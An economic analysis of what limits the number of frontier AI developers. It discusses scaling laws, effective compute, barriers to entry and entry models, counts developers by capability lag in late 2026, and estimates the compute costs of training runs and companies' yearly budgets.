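# Whether data, compute or algorithms determine how many frontier AI developers exist

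## The three inputs and what it means for one of them to limit entry

A frontier AI developer is an organisation whose best model is no more than six months behind the most capable model anywhere. Only a few organisations qualify. Building such a model requires computing power (compute), training data, and algorithms together with the know-how to use them. Many companies, universities and governments have one or two of these inputs and would like to become frontier developers, and the question is which input stops them.

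The answer matters for safety because every frontier developer has to make its own models safe, and some public body has to check that it does. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper on rules for models trained with more than a set amount of compute, Heim and Koessler (2024) point out that oversight gets more expensive as cheaper hardware and better algorithms bring more organisations under the rules. Having very few developers is also dangerous. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the market for large AI models, Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue that if AI comes to do most cognitive work, a concentrated market would give the owners of the models power far beyond the economy.

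The number can also change quickly. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described OpenAI's GPT-4 as having a clear technological lead. By November 2024, they counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4. That model dated from March 2023, so beating it was easier than keeping up with the leaders, but the count shows how quickly a lead can disappear. The leaders' current advantage is more likely to last if it consists of data centres, which each rival would have to build and pay for, than if it consists of published methods, which rivals can adopt at almost no cost.

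### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training adjusts these parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the model goes through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each one from those before it. After each batch, the training program changes the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The resulting model has broad knowledge and can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks.

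Post-training turns the pretrained model into something useful, and much of it is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempts, and the training program makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from people who rank the outputs, as Abbott and Marar describe in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, or from a program that checks whether the code runs or the answer is right. Heim and Koessler estimate that post-training can yield gains equivalent to up to 5 to 20 times more training compute, usually for about 1% of the cost of pretraining. Those figures date from 2024, and developers have relied much more on post-training since. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) attributes recent advances, including the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, to learning from high-quality records of problem-solving and to more computation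 when the model runs.

Running the model is the last stage, and it uses compute for every token the model produces. Models tend to do better on hard problems when they can work at length or make many attempts. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts are also the training material, so a developer that is short of chips to run its models is also short of material to train them on.

Training compute is a count of arithmetic operations (FLOP), not a speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. A training run of 10^27 FLOP, a round figure used as the reference run in the examples below, would take that chip more than five million weeks. Developers also need compute for the experiments that come before a large run.

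Data covers the text, code and images used for pretraining, as well as human demonstrations and rankings, tasks with checkable answers, and records of how people use a product. Algorithms are the structure of the model, the training procedure, the recipe for filtering and mixing data, and the engineering that keeps thousands of chips working on one job. Some of this is in published papers, and the rest is in private code and the knowledge of the people who wrote it. Data and algorithms overlap in practice. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measures how efficiently different developers use compute, and it counts a good dataset, or a stronger model to learn from, as part of a developer's proprietary technology.

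### The scaling law

Researchers know most about how the inputs combine in pretraining. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. For each they recorded the loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as the model improves. One formula fitted the results:

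L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters on the right are constants that the researchers estimate from the runs. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. Increasing N reduces only the A/N^α term, and increasing D reduces only the B/D^β term.

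Compute comes in through an approximation that Hoffmann and colleagues credit to the group behind *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

C ≈ 6ND

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two for the prediction and four for calculating the adjustment. For Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, this gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, against 5.76 × 10^23 in Hoffmann and colleagues' fuller count. With C fixed, a bigger model must train on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a developer does best to increase model size and text in equal proportion as compute grows. They tested this by training Chinchilla with Gopher's compute, a quarter of its parameters and more than four times its text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. This gain was purely algorithmic, since it took no extra compute, and anyone who read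 the paper could use the method.

The constants took longer to get right. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the published constants did not fit them, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. This difference affects whether data will run short. At 20 tokens per parameter, the reference run trains a model of 2.9 trillion parameters on 58 trillion tokens. At 70, the same compute would call for 108 trillion tokens.

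The corrected constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085, β = 0.366) also show what happens to a developer that is short of one input. For the reference run, the size penalty is about 0.022 and the data penalty about 0.019, for a total of 0.042. Suppose a rival can get only a tenth of the text, 5.8 trillion tokens, and uses each token once. Its data penalty alone is 0.045, which already exceeds the reference run's total, so the rival cannot catch up however much compute it puts into a bigger model. Now suppose another rival has ample text but a tenth of the compute. Its lowest possible total penalty is about 0.063, and most of the text goes unused because the rival lacks the compute to process it. The inputs are complements in the sense that each is worth more when the others are plentiful.

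The reference run is about 1,700 times larger than Chinchilla's, though, and the formula is unreliable when extrapolated that far. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the same formula, arguably still the most popular one, to four published sets of training runs. They then found other constants that matched the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure, and extended each fit to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The fits disagreed about the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 14 in the mildest case and 146 in the worst. Reusing text or adding synthetic data (training data that a model or program produces) would also loosen the limit in the example. Loss is also only a proxy for capability, although the two tend to improve together. These problems make the example's exact figures unreliable, but they don't affect the complementarity,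 which follows from the shape of the formula.

### Effective compute

Algorithms do not appear in C ≈ 6ND. A better algorithm gives a lower loss from the same N and D, and researchers express that gain as the compute it saves. Compute efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by compute efficiency relative to a base year. If a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to reach a capability that would have taken 10^27 FLOP with base-year methods, its relative efficiency is 10 and its effective compute is 10^27 FLOP. According to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, one unit of compute now does what took two or more units a year earlier.

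The idea of effective compute goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. More computation accounted for a factor of 300,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 25. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) builds the same idea into the scaling law, with separate measures of effective parameters and effective data, so that a better method counts as if the model were larger or the training text longer.

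The measure has two weaknesses that matter for entry. First, Heim and Koessler stress that effective compute is always relative to some test of performance, and nobody has agreed on the test. A developer can look ten times as efficient as its rival on mathematics and no better on anything else. Second, the gain from a new method can vary with the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines this gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) does as well as the old one with C. If f is 10 at 10^27 FLOP and 2 at 10^23, a small laboratory that copies the method gains far less from it than the leader. The laboratory would also have had trouble discovering the method, since most of the advantage appears at amounts of compute it does not have.

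Better algorithms can substitute for chips in effective compute, but only until competitors adopt them. A developer with a tenfold efficiency advantage needs a tenth of the chips to match its rivals. If the method spreads, everyone's effective compute rises tenfold, and the developer with fewer chips is behind by the same ratio as before. An input can therefore account for much of the progress in AI without keeping anyone out. To limit entry, it has to be something the leaders have and other organisations lack.

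### Two meanings of "barrier to entry"

Economists have disagreed for decades about what counts as a barrier to entry. *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) sets out the two definitions that dominate the debate. Joe Bain defined a barrier as anything that lets established firms keep their prices above the lowest achievable cost over the long run without attracting newcomers. His list included economies of scale and large capital requirements. George Stigler defined a barrier more narrowly, as a cost that newcomers have to bear but established firms do not.

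The two can lead to opposite conclusions about AI. If a competitive training run costs every developer the same, that cost is not a barrier in Stigler's sense, however large it is. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, a submission to the US Federal Trade Commission, Manne, Morris and colleagues (2019) applied this reasoning to data. They saw no reason why data should cost a newcomer more than it had cost the incumbents, and concluded that it was unlikely to be a barrier. Abbott and Marar go further and would call an entry cost a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than the proposed remedy would.

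These positions concern when a competition authority should step in, and they may well be right about that. They don't settle how many developers there will be, because a cost that is fair, efficient and the same for everyone can still leave room for only three firms. Carlton (2004), in *Why Barriers to Entry are Barriers to Understanding*, gives the example of a government that limits an industry to 100 firms, with licences that can be traded on an open market. Every firm pays the going price and earns a normal return, so Stigler's definition is not met, yet there will never be a 101st firm. Similarly, in Schmalensee's model the number of entrants depends on what entry costs the entrant, not on the gap between that cost and the incumbent's.

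So we should use Bain's definition for counting developers. Stigler's still helps with the narrower question of whether newcomers can displace incumbents. If publishers now charge for text that the first developers collected free, an equally well-run newcomer starts at a disadvantage.

Carlton's main complaint about both definitions is that they ignore time. He would rather ask how many years entry takes than whether it eventually happens. This matters in AI because the frontier moves. An organisation that needs four years to assemble what the leaders have today will be far behind them by the time it finishes.

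### How many firms a market can hold

The usual way to calculate how many firms will enter when each pays the same cost is with a model that goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1838. In it, firms sell the same product, each decides how much to produce, and the price depends on total output. The lecture notes *Static Models of Oligopoly* give a short version. The price is p = 1 − X/S, where X is total output and S is the size of the market. Each firm pays a fixed cost F to enter and nothing per unit after that.

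A firm that produces x earns x(1 − X/S). It expands until a little more output adds nothing to its earnings, which happens when

1 − X/S − x/S = 0.

With n identical firms, X = nx, and so each produces x = S/(n + 1) and the price is 1/(n + 1). Each firm's earnings, before it subtracts the cost of entry, are the product of the two: S/(n + 1)^2. Newcomers keep arriving as long as this covers F. Setting the two equal gives

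n = √(S/F) − 1,

rounded down, since there are no fractional firms.

| Market size S | Fixed cost F | Firms the market can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 16 | 1 |
| 400 | 4 | 9 |
| 400 | 16 | 4 |

With S = 100 and F = 4, four firms earn 4 each and just cover their costs. If F alone rises to 16, the market supports only one firm, because two would earn only about 11 each. If the market alone quadruples, the number of firms rises from 4 to 9, not 16, because each new firm also lowers the price.

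If the market and the fixed cost both quadruple, there are still four firms. The economist John Sutton built a theory on this possibility and tested it against twenty food and drink markets in six countries in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton 2007, first published in 1991). In many industries, firms choose their fixed cost when they decide how much to spend on advertising or research, and a larger market makes it worth spending more. Economists call this spending an endogenous sunk cost. It is endogenous because competition determines it, and sunk because a firm that leaves cannot get the money back. As Carlton summarises the result, an industry can grow without becoming less concentrated, because the growth goes into better products instead of more firms. *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry*, a study of Chile, describes the theory's main implication as large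 markets with only a few large firms.

Frontier training fits this description closely. The size of a competitive run depends on how much compute the leaders find worth paying for, and Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that the training compute of AI models had been growing about fourfold a year since 2010. Cheaper chips therefore don't necessarily let new developers in. If the price of compute halves and the leaders respond by buying twice as much, a newcomer faces the same bill as before.

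The formula is better at predicting whether the number of firms will rise or fall than at predicting the number itself. It assumes fairly mild competition, whereas Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that competition among the leading laboratories was close to the Bertrand kind, in which firms undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of running the product. If the products were identical, only one firm could then recover its fixed cost. Differences between products allow more firms to do so, because each firm keeps some customers who prefer its version. *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019) gives a more general formula in which each firm's earnings shrink as the cost of producing a unit rises, so higher running costs reduce the number of firms even if training costs stay the same.

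The money doesn't have to come from customers either. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of only $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023, when many companies were spending heavily in the hope that the market would grow much larger. Meta gave its Llama models away because it made its money from advertising. A government might pay for a model without expecting any revenue. S is better read as what backers expect to get out of a frontier model, in money or otherwise, and F as the cost of keeping up with the leaders.

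### A test for the limiting input

F is a single total that includes chips, data licences and researchers' salaries, and the formula works the same whichever of them makes it large. F must therefore be separated into its parts to find the limiting input, which is the one an excluded organisation would need more of before it could enter.

An input keeps a particular organisation out of the frontier only if the organisation cannot obtain or replace it at a price it can pay before the leaders have moved on. The organisation might buy the input, make it (as when a developer generates synthetic data), copy it from a published paper or by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or use more of something else instead. This test is more useful than asking which input is the most important, because a model cannot be made without all of them. *iCoder-27B* (2026),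 a report on a coding model whose development an AI agent led, describes the making of a model as a tightly coupled stack, in which choices about data affect the training, the post-training, the evaluation and then the next round of decisions.

The condition about price is needed because an input can be openly for sale and still limit entry if only a few buyers can raise the money for the quantity required.

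If every answer is no, the remaining question is whether more of this input alone would let the organisation in. Suppose a university group knows the published methods and has collected a large body of text but owns few chips. If it would produce a frontier model once it had the leaders' chips, compute is its limiting input. If it would produce a mediocre one because it has never run a job of that size, know-how is limiting as well. More chips would not help an investment fund that has a full data centre but no engineers. A publisher with a superb archive lacks both compute and know-how, so no single input would get it in.

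Different outsiders can therefore have different limiting inputs. The number of frontier developers depends mainly on what limits the organisations closest to joining, those that would enter if one thing changed. If these are large technology companies with plenty of chips, the lack of chips at most universities does little to explain the number. The limiting input can also change as chip factories expand, methods leak and the stock of unused public text shrinks, so an input that limited entry in 2023 may not be the one that limits it now.

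## Deciding who counts as a frontier developer and counting them

We have to decide who is at the frontier before we can find out what keeps others out, and the number of frontier developers depends heavily on the definition. On one set of scores, two developers were within three months of the best model on 1 September 2026, five were within six months, and ten were within a year. Other definitions use the compute that went into a developer's largest model, the chips the developer can use, or the wording of a law, and they produce different lists.

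### Capability lag

Capability lag is the most direct definition, because it concerns what models can do, regardless of how developers built them. Measuring it requires a common scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The ECI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). For each benchmark, Epoch fits a curve that relates a model's general capability to its expected score. It infers how hard each benchmark is from models tested on several of them, so models from different years can share a scale even after the older tests become too easy. Epoch set the units arbitrarily by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, up from 6 points a year for the previous kind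 of model.

A developer is within six months of the frontier if its best model scores at least as high as the record six months earlier. On 1 March 2026, the record was 156.22, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scores 157.33, so Moonshot counted on 1 September. xAI did not, because its Grok 4.6 scores 156.15 and fell 0.07 points short. Epoch's 90% interval for Grok 4.6 runs from 154.48 to 158.27, so the model's true score could be high enough for xAI to count.

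The lag in months also depends on how one measures it, because models rarely have the same score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes comparing a follower with the next record above it, with the next record below it, or with a smooth line through the records. For Kimi K3 on its release date, these methods give lags of 4.4, 5.3 and 5.1 months. scaling01 prefers the smooth line, but the rule above corresponds to the first method, which gives followers the shortest lag. If Epoch's trend line replaced the actual record, the score needed on 1 September would rise to about 158.1, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model that scored that high.

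Benchmark scores can mislead because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) do this more aggressively, in which case their true lag is longer than their scores suggest. Results from a newer test of tax work, Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, are consistent with this. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra 4.8%, while Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max passed none. But an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the marking scheme, so a model whose work is only moderately worse can score zero.

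Scores also shift when Epoch AI adds data and refits its curves. Meta's Muse Spark has 154.57 points in one Epoch table and 152.56 in the September data. The leaders take almost two months to improve by that much.

Unreleased models are a bigger problem. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Dating the frontier by releases misses those four months, so a follower that seems five months behind may be nine.

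### Training compute, chips and the law

A definition based on training compute is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before it starts, and a regulator doesn't need to test anything. But the leading developers no longer publish the figure. Epoch AI lists no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it labels its estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, as speculative.

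Even with accurate figures, ranking developers by training compute would give an odd list. It would show who used the most compute on a single model, but some other developers get similar results with far less. Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, also speculative, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, over seven times as much as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out five months after Grok 4 and scored within half a point of it, with less than a hundredth of the compute.

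A developer's stock of compute is more useful for predicting who could train a frontier model next. But developers also use chips to serve customers, and many rent the chips they use. A list that includes both the cloud company that owns a data centre and the developer that trains there counts the same chips twice. Data are also limited. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* describes estimates of chip use for only five laboratories, and Epoch AI leaves Alibaba out of its company database for lack of data, although Alibaba is one of the five developers within six months on the ECI. Epoch AI also says it has "no formal criteria" for which companies it covers.

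Companies need to know in advance whether they have legal duties, so a legal definition needs a clear threshold more than a perfect one. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, while California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. If Epoch's estimates are right, Grok 4 exceeds both thresholds and GPT-5 exceeds only the EU's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about as capable as GPT-5 but, at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, falls just below the EU threshold. A fixed threshold also covers more developers each year as training runs grow, even if the number at the frontier stays the same.

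All four definitions need a rule about derived models. In July 2023, two days after Meta released Llama 2, Stability AI released Stable Beluga 2, a version of Llama 2 with extra training. It scores three points higher on the ECI than the original, so a count by score alone would have put Stability AI ahead of Meta, which did most of the work. Licensed models raise the same problem. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes GitHub's Copilot Fusion as a combination of Anthropic and OpenAI models, so it does not make GitHub a third developer. The simplest rule is to count only organisations that pretrained the model themselves.

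### The count in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes the best-known alternative to the ECI. Its Intelligence Index also combines several tests, but gives more weight to office work and coding by AI agents. In July, the firm's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six developers with a model above 50 points, up from two in early June. The 50-point cut-off is arbitrary. The choice of index also affects how far a model appears to lag the leader. Kimi K3 scored 57, higher than any model released before Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, so on this index it was about five weeks behind the leader when it came out, compared with 4.4 months on the ECI.

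Lags on this index are hard to follow over time because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests. In early September, it gave 53 points to GPT-6 Astra and 48 to Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. On the current version, GPT-6 Astra has 57 points (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*) and Meta's model has 37 (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark 1.3*). The gap grew from five points to twenty although neither model had changed.

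The table below therefore gives each developer's lag on the ECI, which is the time since a model from another developer, or a newer model from the same one, first beat the ECI score shown. A question mark means that Epoch's 90% interval for the model includes the score needed for the six-month or twelve-month window, so the developer could be inside or outside that window. The table also gives two results from Artificial Analysis. The first is each developer's place on the Intelligence Index on 4 September (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The second, from *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, is the score of the developer's best model in late November on tasks from 44 occupations, which the firm rates through blind comparisons of the finished work.

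| Developer | Best model on the ECI by 1 September 2026 | ECI score, 1 September | Lag on 1 September, months | Index place, 4 September | Work-task score, late November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 162.48 | 0 | 1 | 1866 |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | 161.71 | 2.8 | 2 | not in top 15 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3, 16 July | 157.33 | 5.9 ? | 5 | 1856 |
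| Google (US) | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 13 August | 157.12 | 5.9 ? | 7 | 1733 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max, 2 August | 156.42 | 5.9 ? | not in top 7 | 1809 |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4.6, 12 August | 156.15 | 6.8 ? | 4 | not in top 15 |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4 Pro 0813, 13 August | 155.18 | 6.8 ? | not in top 7 | 1746 |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark 1.2, 5 August | 155.16 | 6.8 ? | 3 | 1857 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2, 16 June | 152.02 | 9.4 | 6 | not in top 15 |
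| Thinking Machines (US) | Inkling-Small, 15 July | 150.17 | 10.8 ? | not in top 7 | not in top 15 |
| MiniMax (China) | M3, 1 June | 147.76 | 12.8 ? | not in top 7 | not in top 15 |
| Nvidia (US) | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 4 June | 143.11 | 17.0 | not in top 7 | not in top 15 |
| Mistral (France) | Medium 3.5, 28 April | 142.51 | 20.5 | not in top 7 | not in top 15 |

On the ECI, two developers are within three months of the frontier, five within six and ten within twelve. The intervals for six developers include six months, so the true number within six months could be anywhere from two to eight.

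The ECI scores also predate the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI each released in September and again in November. By 5 December, a developer needed 161.71 points to be within six months of the frontier, because GPT-5.5 Pro had set that record by early June. On 1 September, none of the followers was within four points of that score.

The followers have released new models too. Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index in late October. On the work tasks, the best model from before September, Claude Opus 5, scores 1730. Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google have all beaten that score with models from September or later, so six developers are within about three months of the frontier on this test. Google beat it by only 3 points, with an uncertainty of 24. OpenAI has no model in the top 15 on the work tasks,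 but its GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the whole Intelligence Index in November, so one test is not enough reason to drop a developer from the count.

The best single estimate for late 2026 is six frontier developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each been first or second on the Intelligence Index since September and belong on any list. Moonshot, Meta and Alibaba probably belong too, given their September scores and their results on the work tasks. DeepSeek and xAI are borderline, and including both would bring the count to eight. Adding Z.ai as a ninth would require trusting the Intelligence Index far more than the ECI.

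### How the leading group has changed since 2023

In September 2023, there was much less room for argument about who was at the frontier. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, called OpenAI the clear market leader, with Google DeepMind second and Anthropic another contender. They may even have overrated OpenAI's competitors. They thought Google's PaLM 2 came close to GPT-4, but the largest version of PaLM 2 now scores 11 points lower on Epoch's ECI, a gap equal to nearly two years' progress at the pace of the time. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the ECI for about a year.

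The 16 laboratories that Korinek and Vipra counted in November 2024 had passed the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard, where users see answers from two models and choose the better one. The leaderboard turns these choices into ratings, and a model's chance of winning follows from its lead Δ in rating points:

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's best model had 1340 points, Google's had 1303, and the original GPT-4 had 1186. OpenAI's model would therefore beat Google's about 55% of the time, which makes them close substitutes. It would beat the original GPT-4 about 71% of the time, so a laboratory could be one of the 16 and still lose most comparisons with the leader.

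GPT-4's score is also a fixed bar, so the number of developers above it can only grow, whereas staying at the frontier means keeping up with newer models. By September 2026, 14 developers in Epoch's data had passed GPT-4's score, including Microsoft with Phi-4, a small model from 2024. In November 2024, five developers were within six months of the frontier on the ECI, compared with the 16 Korinek and Vipra counted. Most of that difference comes from the choice of test, since even with the original GPT-4 as the bar, only six developers in Epoch's data had passed it by then. Epoch scores fewer models than LMSYS does, and pleasing users in a short chat may be easier than doing well on hard benchmarks.

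Applying the six-month rule to earlier dates, with the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026, gives a surprisingly steady number.

| Date | ECI score needed | Developers within six months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2023 | 126.19 (GPT-4) | OpenAI |
| 1 September 2024 | 126.51 (Claude 3 Opus) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral |
| 1 September 2025 | 142.67 (o1) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Alibaba |
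| 1 September 2026 | 156.22 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Moonshot |

The count was five in each of the last three years, although the score needed to qualify rose by 30 points. (It may have been six in 2024, because Epoch has no score for the first version of xAI's Grok-2, released that August.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Google qualified every year, but the other two developers changed. Mistral fell from the leading group to more than a year and a half behind. Meta dropped out, then returned in April 2026 with what Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) described as its first frontier-class model in a year.

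The entry model in the previous section would predict roughly this result if the cost of keeping up had grown about as fast as the rewards. The number of frontier developers would then stay the same, even if the developers themselves changed. Three observations with wide margins of error are weak evidence for that, and counts on other dates would differ.

The top-ranked model changes more often than the group of frontier developers. The top position on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. But the same three companies set all of those records. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Because that average is so close to six months, a single release can move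 a Chinese developer into or out of the count.

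## Working out what the compute costs and who can get it

Compute is the easiest of the three inputs to price, because companies rent AI chips by the hour. But the price of a single training run is far below what frontier developers spend.

### The cost of one training run

Take the reference run of 10^27 FLOP on chips with a rated speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is about right for an Nvidia H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Suppose they reach 40% of the rated speed, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The run then takes

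10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^12 chip-seconds,

which is about 690 million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, it costs $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion.

Rental prices rose in 2026. According to *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. At $2.35, the run costs $1.6 billion. Renting without a long contract costs more. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), written for the rental marketplace Akash, cites a median of about $3.39. The October 2026 version of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) gives $5.97 for prepaid H100s from Amazon's cloud service, which would bring the run to $4.1 billion. The contract price is the better guide because a developer that needs a very large number of chips for months would sign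 a contract.

The 40% is less certain than the price. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining Chinese models, because the H800 chips they assumed were used have slower memory and connections than the H100. They also assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. With their ranges, the reference run costs $1.2 billion to $5.6 billion.

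Reinforcement learning uses chips even less efficiently, since the model spends most of that stage producing attempts. Denain and Wu put its utilisation at 5% to 20%. If half of the reference run's operations were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the run would take 1.7 billion chip-hours, two and a half times the original. Other changes lower the cost. Going by Denain and Wu's figures, training in 8-bit arithmetic gives about 50% more operations per second. AI chips also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

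The developer also needs all the chips at the same time. Epoch AI argues that there are economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, because a rival that starts later with better chips and methods can finish first. A developer needs about 106,000 H100s to complete the reference run in nine months, or about 317,000 to complete it in three. Those 317,000 chips would draw roughly 350 megawatts if they used as much power per unit of processing as OpenAI's chips did at the end of 2025.

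### From one run to a year's budget

The most common error in claims about the cost of AI is to treat the final training run as the whole cost. Allen told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.576 million covered only the last successful pretraining run of one model. Before such a run, a developer also uses compute to test ideas at small and medium scale, generate synthetic data, and train models it never releases. Some jobs crash and have to start again.

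Denain and Wu estimated what share of a company's spending on compute for research and development (R&D) goes to final training runs. They took each company's R&D compute spending over a year, estimated the training compute of the models it released about a quarter later, and converted that compute into dollars. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and the final runs of its released models accounted for 9.6% of this. Two much smaller Chinese developers published their accounts when they went public in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of the $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D compute and 12.3% of the $216 million Z.ai spent.

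These shares have wide margins of error. About 40% of MiniMax's training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, which is a lower limit because the total still includes experiments for those models. The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final run's share of the operations performed is probably higher. Still, the final run was well under a third of the cost for all three companies, though they differ greatly in size.

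R&D compute is not the whole budget either. Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of three developers:

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute to serve users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and other costs | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

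The Chinese figures come from published accounts. Anthropic's come from press reports of its own projections late in the year, and they may be too low. They imply a loss of $5.2 billion, while Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus showed a loss of $42 billion, or about $8 billion excluding a $34 billion accounting charge.

We can estimate the entry budget by assuming that a newcomer's final runs add up to one reference run a year and that it divides its spending as these companies do.

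| Step | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | 690 million chip-hours at $2 to $3 | $1.4–2.1 billion |
| All R&D compute | The final run is 9.6% to 22.6% of it | $6–22 billion |
| Whole company | R&D compute is 42% to 59% of expenses | $10–51 billion |

The top of the range is too high for most newcomers, because it combines the least favourable figure at every step and assumes that salaries grow in proportion to compute. The bottom is more credible, and can be checked against rental prices. Of the five American laboratories with the most compute, xAI had the least at the end of 2025, with about 615,000 H100-equivalents. Renting that many for a year at $2.35 an hour would cost $12.7 billion, or somewhat less with newer chips. So an organisation that wants to develop frontier models at the scale of the American leaders should expect to spend at least $10 billion a year,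 and should expect that figure to rise. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

A follower may need far less compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is about as capable as GPT-5, used a hundredth of the compute of the reference run. On the same assumptions, its final run would cost $13 million to $20 million, and the R&D compute supporting that run would cost perhaps $60 million to $210 million. Z.ai and MiniMax spent about this much. In September 2026, Z.ai was 9 months behind the frontier and MiniMax was 13 months behind, though both had probably increased their spending by then.

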